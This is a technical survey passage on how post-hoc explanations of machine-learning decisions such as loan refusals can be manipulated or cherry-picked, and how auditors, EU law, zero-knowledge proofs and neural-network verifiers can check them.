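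Two later works make broader claims. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that post-hoc explanations can't support a challenge to a decision because they have no formal relationship to the reasoning that produced it. This is too sweeping, since a gradient has an exact mathematical relationship to the model. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, call post-hoc methods structurally incapable of certifying that a model reasons fairly. If "certify" means to guarantee this for every input, no finite number of queries can do it, but the same limit applies to the direct tests that Bordt and colleagues recommend. Testing on realistic cases partly addresses this limit, because a developer who disguises the model's behaviour on those cases must also treat some real people differently.

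### Combining several methods

Averaging several explanations helps against an attacker who has targeted only one of them. In an example from Baniecki and Biecek, an attacker changed an image's guided-backpropagation map to resemble another image's, but the average of three other methods' maps stayed much closer to the original. Averaging mostly stops an outsider who controls the input. Noppel and Wressnegger add that such attacks generally don't carry over to other explanation methods, except within the same family or when the attacker targets several methods at once.

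Combining explanation methods is less effective against the developer. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) tested combinations of LIME and SHAP on models that hide bias by behaving differently on unrealistic inputs. Some combinations detected the bias substantially better than either method alone. However, both methods query the model with unrealistic inputs, so a developer who exploits that weakness can affect both.

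### Querying only realistic inputs

If the explainer's queries look like real cases, the developer's model can't tell them apart. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja created queries with data generators, which learn how features go together and produce new cases to match, instead of using the usual random changes. They made the test harder by letting the simulated developer use the same generators.

The best generator, built from random decision trees, made LIME considerably more resilient on records of American defendants and German bank clients, but not on data about crime in American communities. The crime dataset has 100 features, many of which depend on each other, such as population shares that must add up to one. The generators probably failed to reproduce these dependencies, which would let the developer's model recognise artificial cases. IME, an older way of estimating Shapley values, was fairly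 resilient without any change.

A drawback of the new sampling is that it considerably changed LIME explanations even for models not built to deceive, though it barely changed their SHAP scores. The examiner also needs realistic data, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to give inspectors access to the training data of sensitive models. But a developer who supplies that data regains some control.

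Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, have the auditor collect the data independently. Their auditor sees only final decisions and knows nothing about the type of model, while the company doesn't know which explainer the auditor uses or when the audit takes place. The auditor first obtains the model's decisions on real cases. For each of the explainer's queries, she finds the nearest real cases and computes

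score = d_other / (d_other + d_same)

where d_same is the distance to neighbours that received the same decision as the query, and d_other is the distance to those that received a different one. If neighbours with the same decision are three times as far away as the others, the score is 0.25, which suggests that the model treats the query unlike the real cases around it. When the explainer's queries score much lower overall than real cases do, the auditor suspects manipulation.

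Carmichael and Scheirer tested this on five manipulated and three unmanipulated models for each explainer. With SHAP, any alarm threshold between 0 and 0.12 caught every manipulation without a false alarm. With LIME, the threshold had to be between 0.11 and 0.12 to do the same. An auditor wouldn't know that narrow range in advance, so the LIME result is much weaker than "every attack detected" suggests.

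The auditor can also discard the suspicious queries and generate new ones until she has enough. In one test on the defendant data, the rank correlation between LIME's explanations and the features the model used was 0.31 for an unmanipulated model and 0.10 for a manipulated one. Discarding suspicious queries raised the manipulated model's correlation to 0.31. Using another check, AXE, Rawal and colleagues scored true explanations above manipulated ones. All these defences work against the developer, but not against a provider who picks among correct explanations, because that provider doesn't need unrealistic inputs.

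### Fixing the settings in advance

If the method, its settings, the comparison group and the random seed are fixed before anyone sees a decision, the provider cannot generate several explanations and choose the one it prefers. With a fixed seed, the 22 reruns would all give the same answer.

Announcing the explanation method in the rules can help the developer, who can then tailor a model to it. An auditor could avoid this by writing the settings down beforehand and disclosing them only once the developer can no longer change the model. Even then, the developer can exploit a weakness shared by the methods the auditor is likely to use, as Carmichael and Scheirer's simulated company does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces the vulnerability of LIME and SHAP to their unrealistic queries, so the settings that control these queries are among the most important to fix in advance.

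### Training for resilience

A developer can train a network so that small changes to the input can't redirect its explanations. One approach, which Noppel and Wressnegger describe, adds a penalty for curvature to the usual training error:

training loss = prediction error + λ‖H‖

H is again the matrix of second derivatives, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Baniecki and Biecek report that networks with smoother surfaces also make it harder to take an input that fools one gradient-based method and use it against another. Mehrpanah and colleagues reduce curvature with less computation by using a larger learning rate.

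This stops the outsider who supplies the input, but not the developer, who runs the training. Noppel and Wressnegger also note that the technique for forging explanations is close to one that some developers use to train models to produce explanations that experts consider right. For example, a developer might reward an image classifier when its map highlights the object instead of the background. It's unclear whether the model then learns to use the object or only to produce maps that highlight it.

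Attackers who tamper with training data face the fewest defences. Baniecki and Biecek found no defence that clearly addressed poisoned data or hidden triggers in models, and Noppel and Wressnegger knew of no work on cleaning training data to counter these attacks. Some general data-cleaning methods use explanations to find suspicious examples, so an attacker who can manipulate explanations may be able to evade them. Noppel and Wressnegger expect that further training on clean data, combined with removing parts of the network, would also remove hidden triggers that affect explanations, but they cite no test of this.

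### Models that are readable by design

A model like the lender's linear formula doesn't need a separate explainer, so the provider loses the freedom to choose one. Bordt and colleagues expected such models to be harder to manipulate but knew of no research that had tested this. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) has since reported a test on two networks that produce explanations as part of their predictions, in which inputs from a dataset of phishing websites were altered to try to change either the prediction or the explanation. The paper states that its results don't establish general robustness against attackers who adapt to the design.

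A neural network is far less readable than a formula with three coefficients. A developer can't easily hide a rule for unrealistic inputs in a short formula, because anyone can read all of it. Discrimination can still enter through a feature that tracks race, such as a postcode, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja cite work showing that such bias is hard to detect even in a completely transparent model. A lender could also publish one formula and score applicants with another. Without a cryptographic proof, an applicant can detect this only by comparing the published formula with the decisions people receive.

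## What the recipient of an explanation can check

A refused loan applicant knows what she put on the form, what the lender decided and how the lender explained it. She can't see the model and rarely sees anyone else's case. An auditor may have thousands of cases but no access to the model. European law entitles the applicant to a true explanation but doesn't clearly give her the right to the means of checking it.

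### The legal entitlement

In the leading case, an Austrian operator refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, after the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria automatically rated her as not creditworthy. The company told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit. A Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought the company should disclose its formula and the value it had assigned to CK for each factor. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the company's account.

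In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula alone nor a description of every step suffices. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. A company that wants to protect trade secrets or other people's data must hand the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

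The Vienna court also asked whether the person must be able to determine that the information is accurate. The Court of Justice merged this question with two others and did not mention this ability in its answer. A false explanation breaks the rule because it doesn't describe what the company "actually applied", but someone still has to notice that it is false. That was easy in CK's case because a very good score contradicted the refusal.

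The EU's AI Act contains a similar right. Article 86, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, but it doesn't mention checking either. The right covers decisions that significantly affect someone and rely on certain high-risk systems, but only where no other EU law already grants it. The trade body Leaseurope notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. An amendment in July 2026 postponed most of the duties for such systems to 2 December 2027. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, places the postponed duties in Chapter III of the Act, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

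### Looking for contradictions across cases

The expert's list of scores would have allowed a consistency check, which compares an explanation with what happened to other people. Suppose the lender tells an applicant that it refuses nearly everyone who earns between £25,000 and £35,000 and owes between £8,000 and £12,000. If applicants pool their letters and find that a third of the people in both ranges got loans, the explanation is false.

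Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many cases such a check needs. They treat an explanation of input x as a region R around x and a simple rule g that is supposed to match the model inside R. The explanation's local loss is the share of cases in the region that the rule gets wrong:

L(E, f, x) = Pr[ g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ in R ]

The auditor chooses an acceptable loss γ, such as 10%, and tries to estimate what share of the lender's explanations have a loss above γ. She receives n randomly drawn cases, each with its decision and explanation, and cannot submit cases of her own.

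She can judge an explanation only if other cases fall inside its region. The number she needs therefore depends on λ, the share of all applicants that the smallest region covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that with fewer than roughly 1/λ cases, any auditor can face a model and an explainer for which her estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. They also gave a procedure that splits the cases into two halves and uses one half to test the explanations in the other. Apart from constants and logarithms, it needs

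n ≈ 1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

where ε₁ is the relative error she accepts in γ and ε₂ is the error she accepts in the final share. With λ = 1%, γ = 10%, ε₁ = 20% and ε₂ = 5%, this comes to about 250,000 cases.

The number of cases needed grows quickly with the number of features because each extra feature shrinks the share of applicants inside the region. Suppose the features are independent and the region includes half of all applicants on each one. With three features, the region covers one applicant in eight, so about 1,250 of 10,000 cases would fall inside it. With 20 features, it covers about one applicant in a million, so probably none of the 10,000 would fall inside except the applicant herself.

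A lender can't always fix this by choosing larger regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe data on three nested spheres in d dimensions, with a model that gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, they prove that any linear rule over a ball around it either gets at least a sixth of the region wrong or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. In 20 dimensions, that share is less than one case in a billion.

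These are worst-case results, so they show only that some lenders could defeat the auditor. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg didn't measure λ for real explanation methods, but they argue convincingly that it is tiny for images, since a map of the important pixels in one photograph would hardly help to classify another. They accept that an audit can work for tables with few features if the explanations are rules over large regions. Their analysis doesn't cover Shapley values, which come with no region or rule that other people's decisions could contradict.

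The most important assumption is that the auditor can't choose her cases. If she could submit 150 realistic applications from inside the region, she could estimate one explanation's local loss to within ten percentage points with 90% confidence, however small λ was. This would work only if the lender couldn't recognise her test applications. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg likewise conclude that auditors need more access to the model, and that groups of users who pool their cases can't guarantee that explanations are trustworthy.

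### Detecting selective choice among counterfactuals

An explanation can pass every consistency check and still hide something, because a lender can choose among several true counterfactuals. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, define this kind of selection. A procedure specifies which models and search methods the lender uses and how it ranks the counterfactuals they produce, including how it breaks ties. The lender is cherry-picking if it reports a counterfactual e with

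rank(e) > 1

The definition depends on the ranking the lender really used, but an auditor sees only the one it claims to have used. Hinns and colleagues give the example of a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. She would have got a loan if she had earned €28,000 and been a man, or if she had earned €26,000, had a permanent job and been 31. The counterfactual that mentions gender ranks first by number of changes, with two against three. The one with the permanent job is slightly closer when the features are rescaled, at a distance of 1.025 against 1.044. Both rankings are standard, so a lender that wants to avoid mentioning gender can look at the results and then announce that it ranks by distance.

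Hinns and colleagues used census records of people's incomes to test how well an auditor could detect this. Their simulated provider hid any counterfactual that changed sex, marital status or family relationship. It searched for counterfactuals by replacing features with values from other people's records, starting with one feature and adding more until the prediction changed.

When the auditor had the code, the random seeds and a stated ranking by distance, it detected the selection by rerunning the procedure on ten cases. When the stated ranking was by number of changes, none of the first ten cases revealed the selection, but eight of the first 100 did. This result is more encouraging than Hinns and colleagues' description of detection as extremely limited in practice. At a rate of 8%, a random sample of 28 cases has a 90% chance of including at least one that reveals the selection. The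 auditor still can't find out about runs that the provider discarded before it wrote down its procedure.

Hidden selection was much harder to detect without the random seeds. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, each averaged over 500 people, in which one run could change any feature and the other could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, so it scored better on a common measure of quality. The choice of seed affected quality as much as the hidden selection did, and sometimes more.

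Quality is only an indirect sign of this kind of selection. An auditor who can query the model could run an unrestricted search for counterfactuals and count how often sensitive features appear. If they appeared in 10% of her counterfactuals, the chance that 50 explanations from the lender would all omit them by luck is about 0.5%. The lender might reply that it leaves out features an applicant can't change, which is a reasonable policy, but that reply would put the omission on record.

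An auditor who sees only the explanations can't detect cherry-picking if the lender may use any model, method and ranking, because any counterfactual could then be the top-ranked one. It helps to limit which models the lender may use. Suppose a lender claims to use a linear formula. It tells a woman earning €40,000 that she would have got the loan if she earned €55,000, and it tells a man earning €60,000 that he would have got it if he earned €45,000. In a linear formula, extra income either always helps or always hurts, so these two explanations are enough to prove the lender's claim false.

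### What an explanation lets its reader rule out

The two letters are useful only because the reader knows something about the model already. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* turns this observation into a general theory. Let F be the set of models that the recipient considers possible. Once she knows the output for x, she can discard every model that would have given a different output, and once she has the explanation she can discard more:

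F_predict = { g in F : g(x) = f(x) }

F_explain = { g in F : g(x) = f(x) and E(g, x) = E(f, x) }

The explanation is informative if discarding those extra models narrows what could happen to other people. Formally, for a random sample S of other inputs,

Pr[ F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S ] > 0

where "F on S" means all the combinations of outputs that models in F can give on the sample. The lender's "overall financial profile" fails this test because every model would come with the same explanation.

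For the refused applicant, who scored 25, suppose she knows that the lender's formula is linear. The gradient (1, −2, 3) and her own score then determine the whole formula, and she can calculate anybody's score. But suppose the formula might also contain tiny ripples:

f(x) = income − 2 × debt + 3 × years + 0.001 × sin(100,000 × (income − 30))

No applicant's score changes by more than 0.001, and hers is still exactly 25, but her gradient for income is now 101. Ripples could give her any gradient without visibly changing anyone's score. If she can't rule them out, the gradient doesn't help her predict any other decision.

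The paper proves similar results for other methods.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient also knows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A limit on the gradient and on how fast it can change |
| Shapley values | A decision tree of any depth | A limit on the depth |
| A rule that holds for most of a region | A decision tree of any depth | A limit on the depth, or that the rule has no exceptions |
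| Some counterfactual | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A limit on the depth, or the counterfactual's score and a limit on how steep the function is |

A counterfactual is informative for all of these models if the recipient knows that it is the nearest one. If £1,000 and one year each count as one unit of distance, the closest successful application to our applicant's is 4.0 units away. If she knows this, she can infer that the lender would refuse every closer application. Practical search methods aren't guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual, so she may learn about only one hypothetical application from the kind of explanation that the Court of Justice suggested.

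For the models in the middle column, the paper proves that any finite number of explanations remains uninformative (for rules, as long as their regions don't overlap). Unlike Bordt and colleagues' argument about opposed interests, this result doesn't depend on anyone's motives, so it applies even to an honest lender who calculates the gradient correctly.

How much this matters in practice depends on the assumptions. The strongest is that the recipient may discard a model only when she is certain it is wrong. By that standard, ordinary test data would be useless too. An auditor who had seen a million of the lender's decisions would know nothing about the next one, because a continuous function can fit all million and still take any value at the next point. People trust test data because trained models rarely behave so strangely, and the same reasoning can make a gradient useful evidence. The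 paper leaves a probabilistic version to future work and accepts that explanations can be useful for exploring data or debugging.

The proof for Shapley values also assumes that the data are continuous. An applicant's Shapley values depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for forms that share at least one entry with hers. If every entry is a precise measurement, nobody else in a sample shares any of hers, so a deep tree can keep her Shapley values fixed while giving everyone else in the sample any output. The proof doesn't cover real forms on which many people tick the same box or enter the same number of years in a job. But the paper also proves that Shapley values can be uninformative on a coarse grid when two features always match in real data, because the values depend partly on unrealistic forms in which the two differ.

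The positive results use a weak standard, under which an explanation counts as informative even if it settles the outcome only for applicants in a tiny region. The paper treats being informative as necessary but far from sufficient. All its results are for tabular data, not text or images.

Von Luxburg, one of the paper's authors, is due to give an invited talk on it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS on 9 December 2026. The abstract proposes adding concrete, valid interpretations to explanations. For example, the lender could tell our applicant that an income of £50,000 would have given her a score of 45, five points above the threshold, and that scores never change by more than 3.75 points per unit of distance. She could then work out that every application within 1.33 units of that one would succeed, including one with £1,000 more debt. This makes the explanation much more useful,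 but only if the limit is correct, and she can't check that without the model either.

### Proving that the lender followed the procedure

A lender could let applicants check more by publishing its model, but lenders usually want to keep their models secret. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) built a five-step system that uses such proofs to show that a lender ran LIME correctly on a fixed model.

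1. **Commitment.** Before anyone applies, the lender publishes a short string calculated from the model's weights. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the lender can't later find different weights that fit it. The network's layout is public. The lender also commits to a secret random number and either commits to LIME's settings or publishes them.

2. **Joint randomness.** The applicant sends a random number of her own with her application. The system adds it to the lender's number and uses the sum as the key for a hash function, which generates LIME's random points. Neither side can control the result, so the lender can't rerun LIME until a convenient explanation appears.

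3. **LIME in provable form.** The lender runs the committed model on each random point and proves that the outputs are correct. Proof software works with whole numbers and can't easily handle functions such as exponentials, so the system rounds the numbers and looks up the exponential weights in a table.

4. **Checking the fit.** LIME's last task is to find the linear weights w with the smallest error plus penalty. Finding them inside the proof would be slow, so the lender finds them outside it and proves only that they are close to the best possible.

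5. **The proof.** The lender sends the decision, the explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model by the agreed procedure. The applicant's computer checks the proof against the published string.

The fourth step relies on the duality gap. Write l(w) for the quantity that LIME minimises. A related function g, the dual, never exceeds the minimum of l, whatever permitted value v someone puts into it. If w* is the best solution, then

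l(w) − l(w*) ≤ l(w) − g(v)

so a small gap on the right proves that w is nearly optimal, even if nobody reveals w*. Take a problem with one weight, l(w) = (3 − w)² + |w|, whose dual is g(v) = 3v − v²/4 for v between −1 and 1. Suppose the lender offers w = 2.4 and v = 1. Then l is 2.76 and g is 2.75, so the lender's solution is within 0.01 of the best possible value. The best weight is actually 2.5, which shows that the tolerance has to be very small if the weights themselves are to be accurate.

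For neural networks and ordinary LIME with 300 random points, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and its size was at most about 13 kilobytes. Yadav and colleagues used a server with 64 processors and 256 gigabytes of memory. In the variant they considered most practical, a proof took 1.17 minutes on average to produce, so one such server could explain about 1,200 refusals a day. To check a proof, the applicant needs almost no computing power and no other people's cases, whereas a consistency check could require hundreds of thousands of cases.

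Another version first looks for a nearby point where the decision changes and runs LIME there. This helps applicants who are far from the threshold, since all the random points around them may get the same decision and leave LIME nothing to fit. In tests, the explanations were at least as faithful as those of ordinary LIME, but a proof took 4.85 minutes to produce and 0.30 seconds to check.

The models were very small. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units and took 14 to 23 features, so each had fewer than 700 weights. The other models were random forests of five or six trees. Rounding the networks' weights to four decimal places lowered accuracy by about 1%. Each explanation requires a proof of 300 model outputs, so larger models would need more computation, but these experiments don't show how much more.

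ExpProof stops a lender from using one model for decisions and another for explanations, and from tampering with LIME's calculation. It doesn't stop a lender from committing to a model already trained to produce innocent-looking explanations. For example, a model could use race when deciding on real applicants but not on the unrealistic points LIME generates. It would pass every step, and the applicant would receive a valid proof that a misleading explanation was computed correctly. Yadav and colleagues say preventing this would require a proof of how the lender trained the model, which they leave to other work.

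An honest lender's explanation can be wrong too. The two-rule lender, for example, switches from judging applicants by debt to judging them by income at 24 months in the job. For an applicant with exactly 24 months, about half of LIME's random points fall below that limit. If the points also spread far enough to cross the income and debt thresholds, LIME will give weight to both features, although only income affected the lender's decision. The proof would correctly confirm that LIME produced this explanation.

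The lender could also disclose how far the linear fit is from the model's outputs, since the proof already calculates that error. The applicant could conclude from a large error that the explanation is crude, but a small error would be weaker evidence that it is accurate. LIME measures the error on the same artificial points that a dishonest developer can prepare for.

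## Proving that an explanation is true of the model

ExpProof can show that a lender calculated a LIME explanation correctly, but the explanation may still misdescribe the model. Proving that an explanation is true requires a proof about the model's outputs for every input the explanation covers. Researchers can do this for sufficient explanations, which name features that guarantee the output as long as they stay fixed. These proofs take a lot of computation, and the largest networks in this work are still small compared with those in everyday applications.

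### Sufficient explanations and two kinds of minimality

For neural networks, the stated range of a sufficient explanation is usually a radius ε around the input x. A set S of features is then sufficient if

class of f(z) = class of f(x) for every z with zᵢ = xᵢ for i in S, and |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all other i

With continuous features this covers infinitely many inputs, so sampling cannot prove it. But the explanation is false if even one other applicant matches the refused one on S, differs by at most ε on everything else and gets the loan. The definition also allows no statistical error, unlike the voting certificates for stability.

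The set of all features is always sufficient, because fixing every feature leaves nothing to vary, but it explains nothing. Researchers therefore look for small sufficient sets. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. A sufficient set is subset-minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient, and cardinally minimal if no other sufficient set has fewer features.

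A subset-minimal set of features may not be cardinally minimal, even for the lender's formula, income − 2 × debt + 3 × years. The refused applicant scores 25 and needs 40, so the refusal stands as long as the free features can add less than 15 points. Suppose her income could vary by £14,000, her debt by £4,000 and her time in the job by two years, which could add 14, 8 and 6 points. Fixing debt and years is sufficient, because income can add only 14 points. Both must be fixed, because freeing debt as well as income could add 22 points, and freeing years as well as income could add 20. But fixing income alone is also sufficient, because debt and years together can add only 14. Both sets are subset-minimal, but only the second is cardinally minimal.

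Anchors, a later method from the creators of LIME, also looks for features that keep the prediction the same, but it relies on random samples. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) tested it by laying each of 100 Anchors explanations of handwritten digits over other images. With 10 other images, 85 of the explanations kept their prediction every time, but with 1,000, only 37 did.

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) checked Anchors against the full definition of sufficiency, using 100 images per dataset. Its explanations were sufficient for 25% of handwritten digits, 17% of traffic signs and 3% of CIFAR-10 photographs. Anchors requires only that most samples keep the prediction, so failing the full definition doesn't always mean failing its own standard. Anchors took about a second or less per image, while provably sufficient explanations took two minutes for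 a digit and nearly three hours for a traffic sign.

### How a verifier reaches a proof

A neural network verifier works with ranges instead of single inputs. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* gives an example with three input features and two classes, in which the network assigns (0, 1, 1) to the second class. To test whether the second and third features are sufficient for this result, the verifier fixes them at 1 and lets the first vary between 0 and 1. One hidden unit computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, so its value must lie between 3 and 5. Carrying such ranges through the network gives a score between 15 and 22 for the first class and between 46 and 55 for the second. The second class therefore scores higher for every value of the first feature in that range, which proves that the other two features are sufficient.

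Ranges calculated like this always contain the true values but are often too wide. For example, a network can compute the maximum of two features as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Suppose a classifier labels an input "low" whenever this maximum is below 1.2, and both features can vary between 0.9 and 1.1. The difference x₁ − x₂ is between −0.2 and 0.2, so the ReLU's output is between 0 and 0.2, and the calculated range for the sum is 0.9 to 1.3. Because the upper limit exceeds 1.2, the calculation fails to prove that the label is always "low", even though the true maximum never exceeds 1.1. The calculation reaches 1.3 only by using 1.1 for x₂ in the first term and 0.9 for x₂ inside the ReLU.

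The verifier can fix this by splitting the problem in two, according to whether the ReLU is on or off. If it is on, the output is x₁, and if it is off, the output is x₂. Neither can exceed 1.1, so both halves of the proof succeed. Computer scientists call this alternation of bounding and splitting "branch and bound". Along the way, the verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in the region that the model classifies differently, and stops if it finds one.

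Each split can double the number of cases, so 50 undecided ReLUs could produce 2⁵⁰ cases, about a thousand trillion. In practice, a verifier stops at a time limit, and a timeout is no evidence for or against the claim being checked. A proof also depends on the software that produced it, which usually works within small numerical tolerances.

Bounds can also be used to score features. In *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022) point out that LIME would need more than 10¹⁹ samples to try every combination of 64 image patches. Their method instead computes an upper bound on how far any other class's score could exceed the predicted class's when all the pixels vary slightly. It then recomputes the bound with one group of pixels fixed, and scores that group by how much the bound drops. Each bound holds for every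 variation allowed in its calculation, but the gap between two upper bounds could be far from the true drop.

### Nine features and the effect of a timeout

The standard way to build a sufficient explanation is the deletion algorithm. It starts with every feature fixed and takes them in some order:

1. Let the next feature vary, along with all those freed so far, and query the verifier.
2. If the verifier proves that the class cannot change, leave the feature free.
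3. If the verifier finds a counterexample, fix the feature again and keep it in the explanation.

One pass is enough for subset-minimality, because if freeing a feature could change the class early on, it still could later, when more features are free.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) illustrates the algorithm on a small ReLU network trained on breast-cancer records with nine features. The example sets ε to 0.6 and takes the features in order. The verifier proves that the first five can vary together without changing the class. It then finds a counterexample for the sixth and runs out of time on the seventh.

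When the verifier times out on a feature, the usual response is to keep that feature in the explanation to be safe. With the seventh feature fixed, the verifier proves that the eighth can vary, then times out again on the ninth. The resulting explanation, {6, 7, 9}, is certainly sufficient but may not be minimal, since the seventh and ninth features were kept only because the verifier timed out.

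De Palma and colleagues instead propose labelling the seventh feature "unknown" and letting it keep varying during the later queries. The verifier then searches a larger region for counterexamples and finds one for the eighth feature and one for the ninth.

| Feature | Timeouts stay fixed | Timeouts keep varying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Invariant | Invariant |
| 6 | Counterexample | Counterfactual |
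| 7 | Timeout | Unknown |
| 8 | Invariant | Counterfactual |
| 9 | Timeout | Counterfactual |
| Explanation | {6, 7, 9} | {6, 7, 8, 9} |

The second explanation is larger but separates the features that demonstrably matter from the one that might not. "Counterfactual" here means only that the class can change when the feature varies together with the invariant and unknown ones. Changing the feature alone may not be enough.

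The example also conflicts with De Palma and colleagues' definition, which requires that the verifier be unable to prove any feature of the explanation unnecessary. The first run proved the eighth feature unnecessary by showing that {6, 7, 9} is sufficient. So the larger explanation is sound, but it isn't the smallest that this verifier could support.

### From twenty units to hundreds of thousands

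Wu and colleagues describe earlier work that proved explanations for networks with one hidden layer of 15 or 20 units, which told two handwritten digits apart. Their own system, VeriX, handled ordinary classifiers for all ten digits. With ε at 5% of the brightness range, its explanations contained 181 of an image's 784 pixels on average and took 175 seconds. For traffic signs, with ε at only 0.5%, they contained 357 pixels and took 854 seconds.

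Those figures depend on the order in which VeriX deletes pixels. It starts with those that affect the network's confidence least, since they are the most likely to be unnecessary. Using a random order increased the digit explanations to 294 pixels. A faster verifier that computes bounds without splitting cut the time to 106 seconds but left 331 pixels in the explanations, because it failed to prove that many of them could vary.

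*Explaining, Fast and Slow* speeds up the queries by shrinking the network. It merges units that behave alike and widens the output ranges to cover the error this introduces, so anything proved about the smaller network also holds for the original. In the three-input example, merging all three hidden units widens the class ranges to 12–28 and 31–59. These don't overlap, so the second and third features are still provably sufficient.

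The third feature is sufficient by itself in the original network, but in the merged network the ranges overlap, at 4–28 and 17–59, so the proof fails. The algorithm then looks for a counterexample and tries it on the original network. If the original network still predicts the same class, the merging caused the failure, and the algorithm splits some of the merged units. Merging only two of the three units gives ranges of 8–22 and 37–55, which don't overlap, and this proves that the third feature is sufficient.

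This cut the average time by 41% for digits, 36% for CIFAR-10 and 56% for traffic signs. With a limit of 100 seconds per digit, explanations shrank from 409 pixels to 204. Both methods would reach the same explanation given unlimited time, so the explanations are smaller only because the method is faster. *FAME* (2026) also works with simplified networks and reports the first proved explanations of this kind for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. It also measures how far these explanations could be from minimal in the worst case.

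De Palma and colleagues' algorithm, FaVeX, saves time between queries. Consecutive queries differ by only a feature or so, which means that the verifier can start from the splits it made last time and look for a counterexample close to where it last searched. FaVeX also tries to free features in large batches first. On networks with 20 or 100 ReLUs, it was up to 16 times as fast as the previous best procedure. These are its results for handwritten digits:

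| ReLUs in the network | Radius ε | Pixels in the explanation | Of these, with a counterexample | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | Not separated | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | Not separated | 48 seconds |
| 24,600 | 0.25 | 255 | 160 | 10 minutes |
| 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 207 | 74 minutes |

The radii grow along with the networks, so network size alone doesn't account for the trend. On CIFAR-10, with a radius of 16/255, explanations for the largest type of network contained 733 of 1,024 pixels and took 109 minutes to compute.

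For the two larger networks, FaVeX let unknown features keep varying, and this mattered more than the faster search. When De Palma and colleagues kept those features fixed, explaining each image on the largest digit network took about four hours, and the verifier found no counterexamples, so every pixel in those explanations was included because of a timeout.

The results for the largest networks are averages over three images. Developers had also trained those networks to resist small input changes, which makes proofs easier. De Palma and colleagues accept that such networks, with tens of millions of weights at most, are small compared with many networks in practical use.

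### Why the smallest explanation is harder still

The deletion algorithm needs one query per feature, and each query can be slow. Finding the smallest explanation is harder, and for a different reason.

Many hard problems belong to a class called NP, in which a "yes" answer is easy to check given the right evidence. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is one of these problems, because anyone who has a counterexample can run the network on it and see the predicted class change. It is harder to check whether some set of five features is enough to guarantee the output. Even after somebody names the five features, checking them means ruling out a counterexample among infinitely many inputs. The question has the form "does a set exist such that, for all inputs, …", and the "for all inputs" part is already hard by itself.

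Questions of this form belong to Σ₂ᴾ, a complexity class one level above NP. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that, under standard assumptions, finding the smallest explanation of a general network can require a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features. Even a perfect verifier that answered instantly would not remove this difficulty. With 20 features there are about a million possible sets, and with 784 pixels there are too many to list.

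**Additive models.** A neural additive model avoids the problem by giving each feature its own small network and adding up the results:

f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The amount by which a free feature can weaken the predicted class no longer depends on the other features, so the total effect is a sum. Freeing the features with the smallest effects first therefore frees as many as possible. The lender's formula is additive, so this method can be applied to it by hand. Years can add up to 6 points and debt up to 8. Their total of 14 does not overturn the refusal, so the smallest explanation is income. Freeing income first would have used up 14 points at once and led to the larger explanation, {debt, years}.

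Bassan and colleagues' 2026 algorithm does the same for neural components, whose worst cases are harder to find. It runs a verifier on each component separately, narrowing the bounds until it can rank the features. It then finds the cut-off by binary search, which takes about five queries of the whole model for 24 features. Even in the worst case, the total number of queries grows only linearly with the size of the model.

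On breast-cancer data, the smallest explanations averaged 4 features and took 36 seconds to compute, while ordinary deletion left about 16 features and took over ten minutes. On home-equity loan data, the algorithm was slower than deletion in the listed order, taking 318 seconds compared with 146, but it reduced the explanation from 15.6 features to 5.6.

Sampling was a poor substitute for queries, even on these simple components. When Bassan and colleagues replaced each query with 1,000 evenly spaced test values, a verifier could confirm only 31% of the explanations on one credit dataset and 25% on the home-equity data. The algorithm frees as many features as it can, so slightly underestimating the effect is probably enough to make it free one too many.

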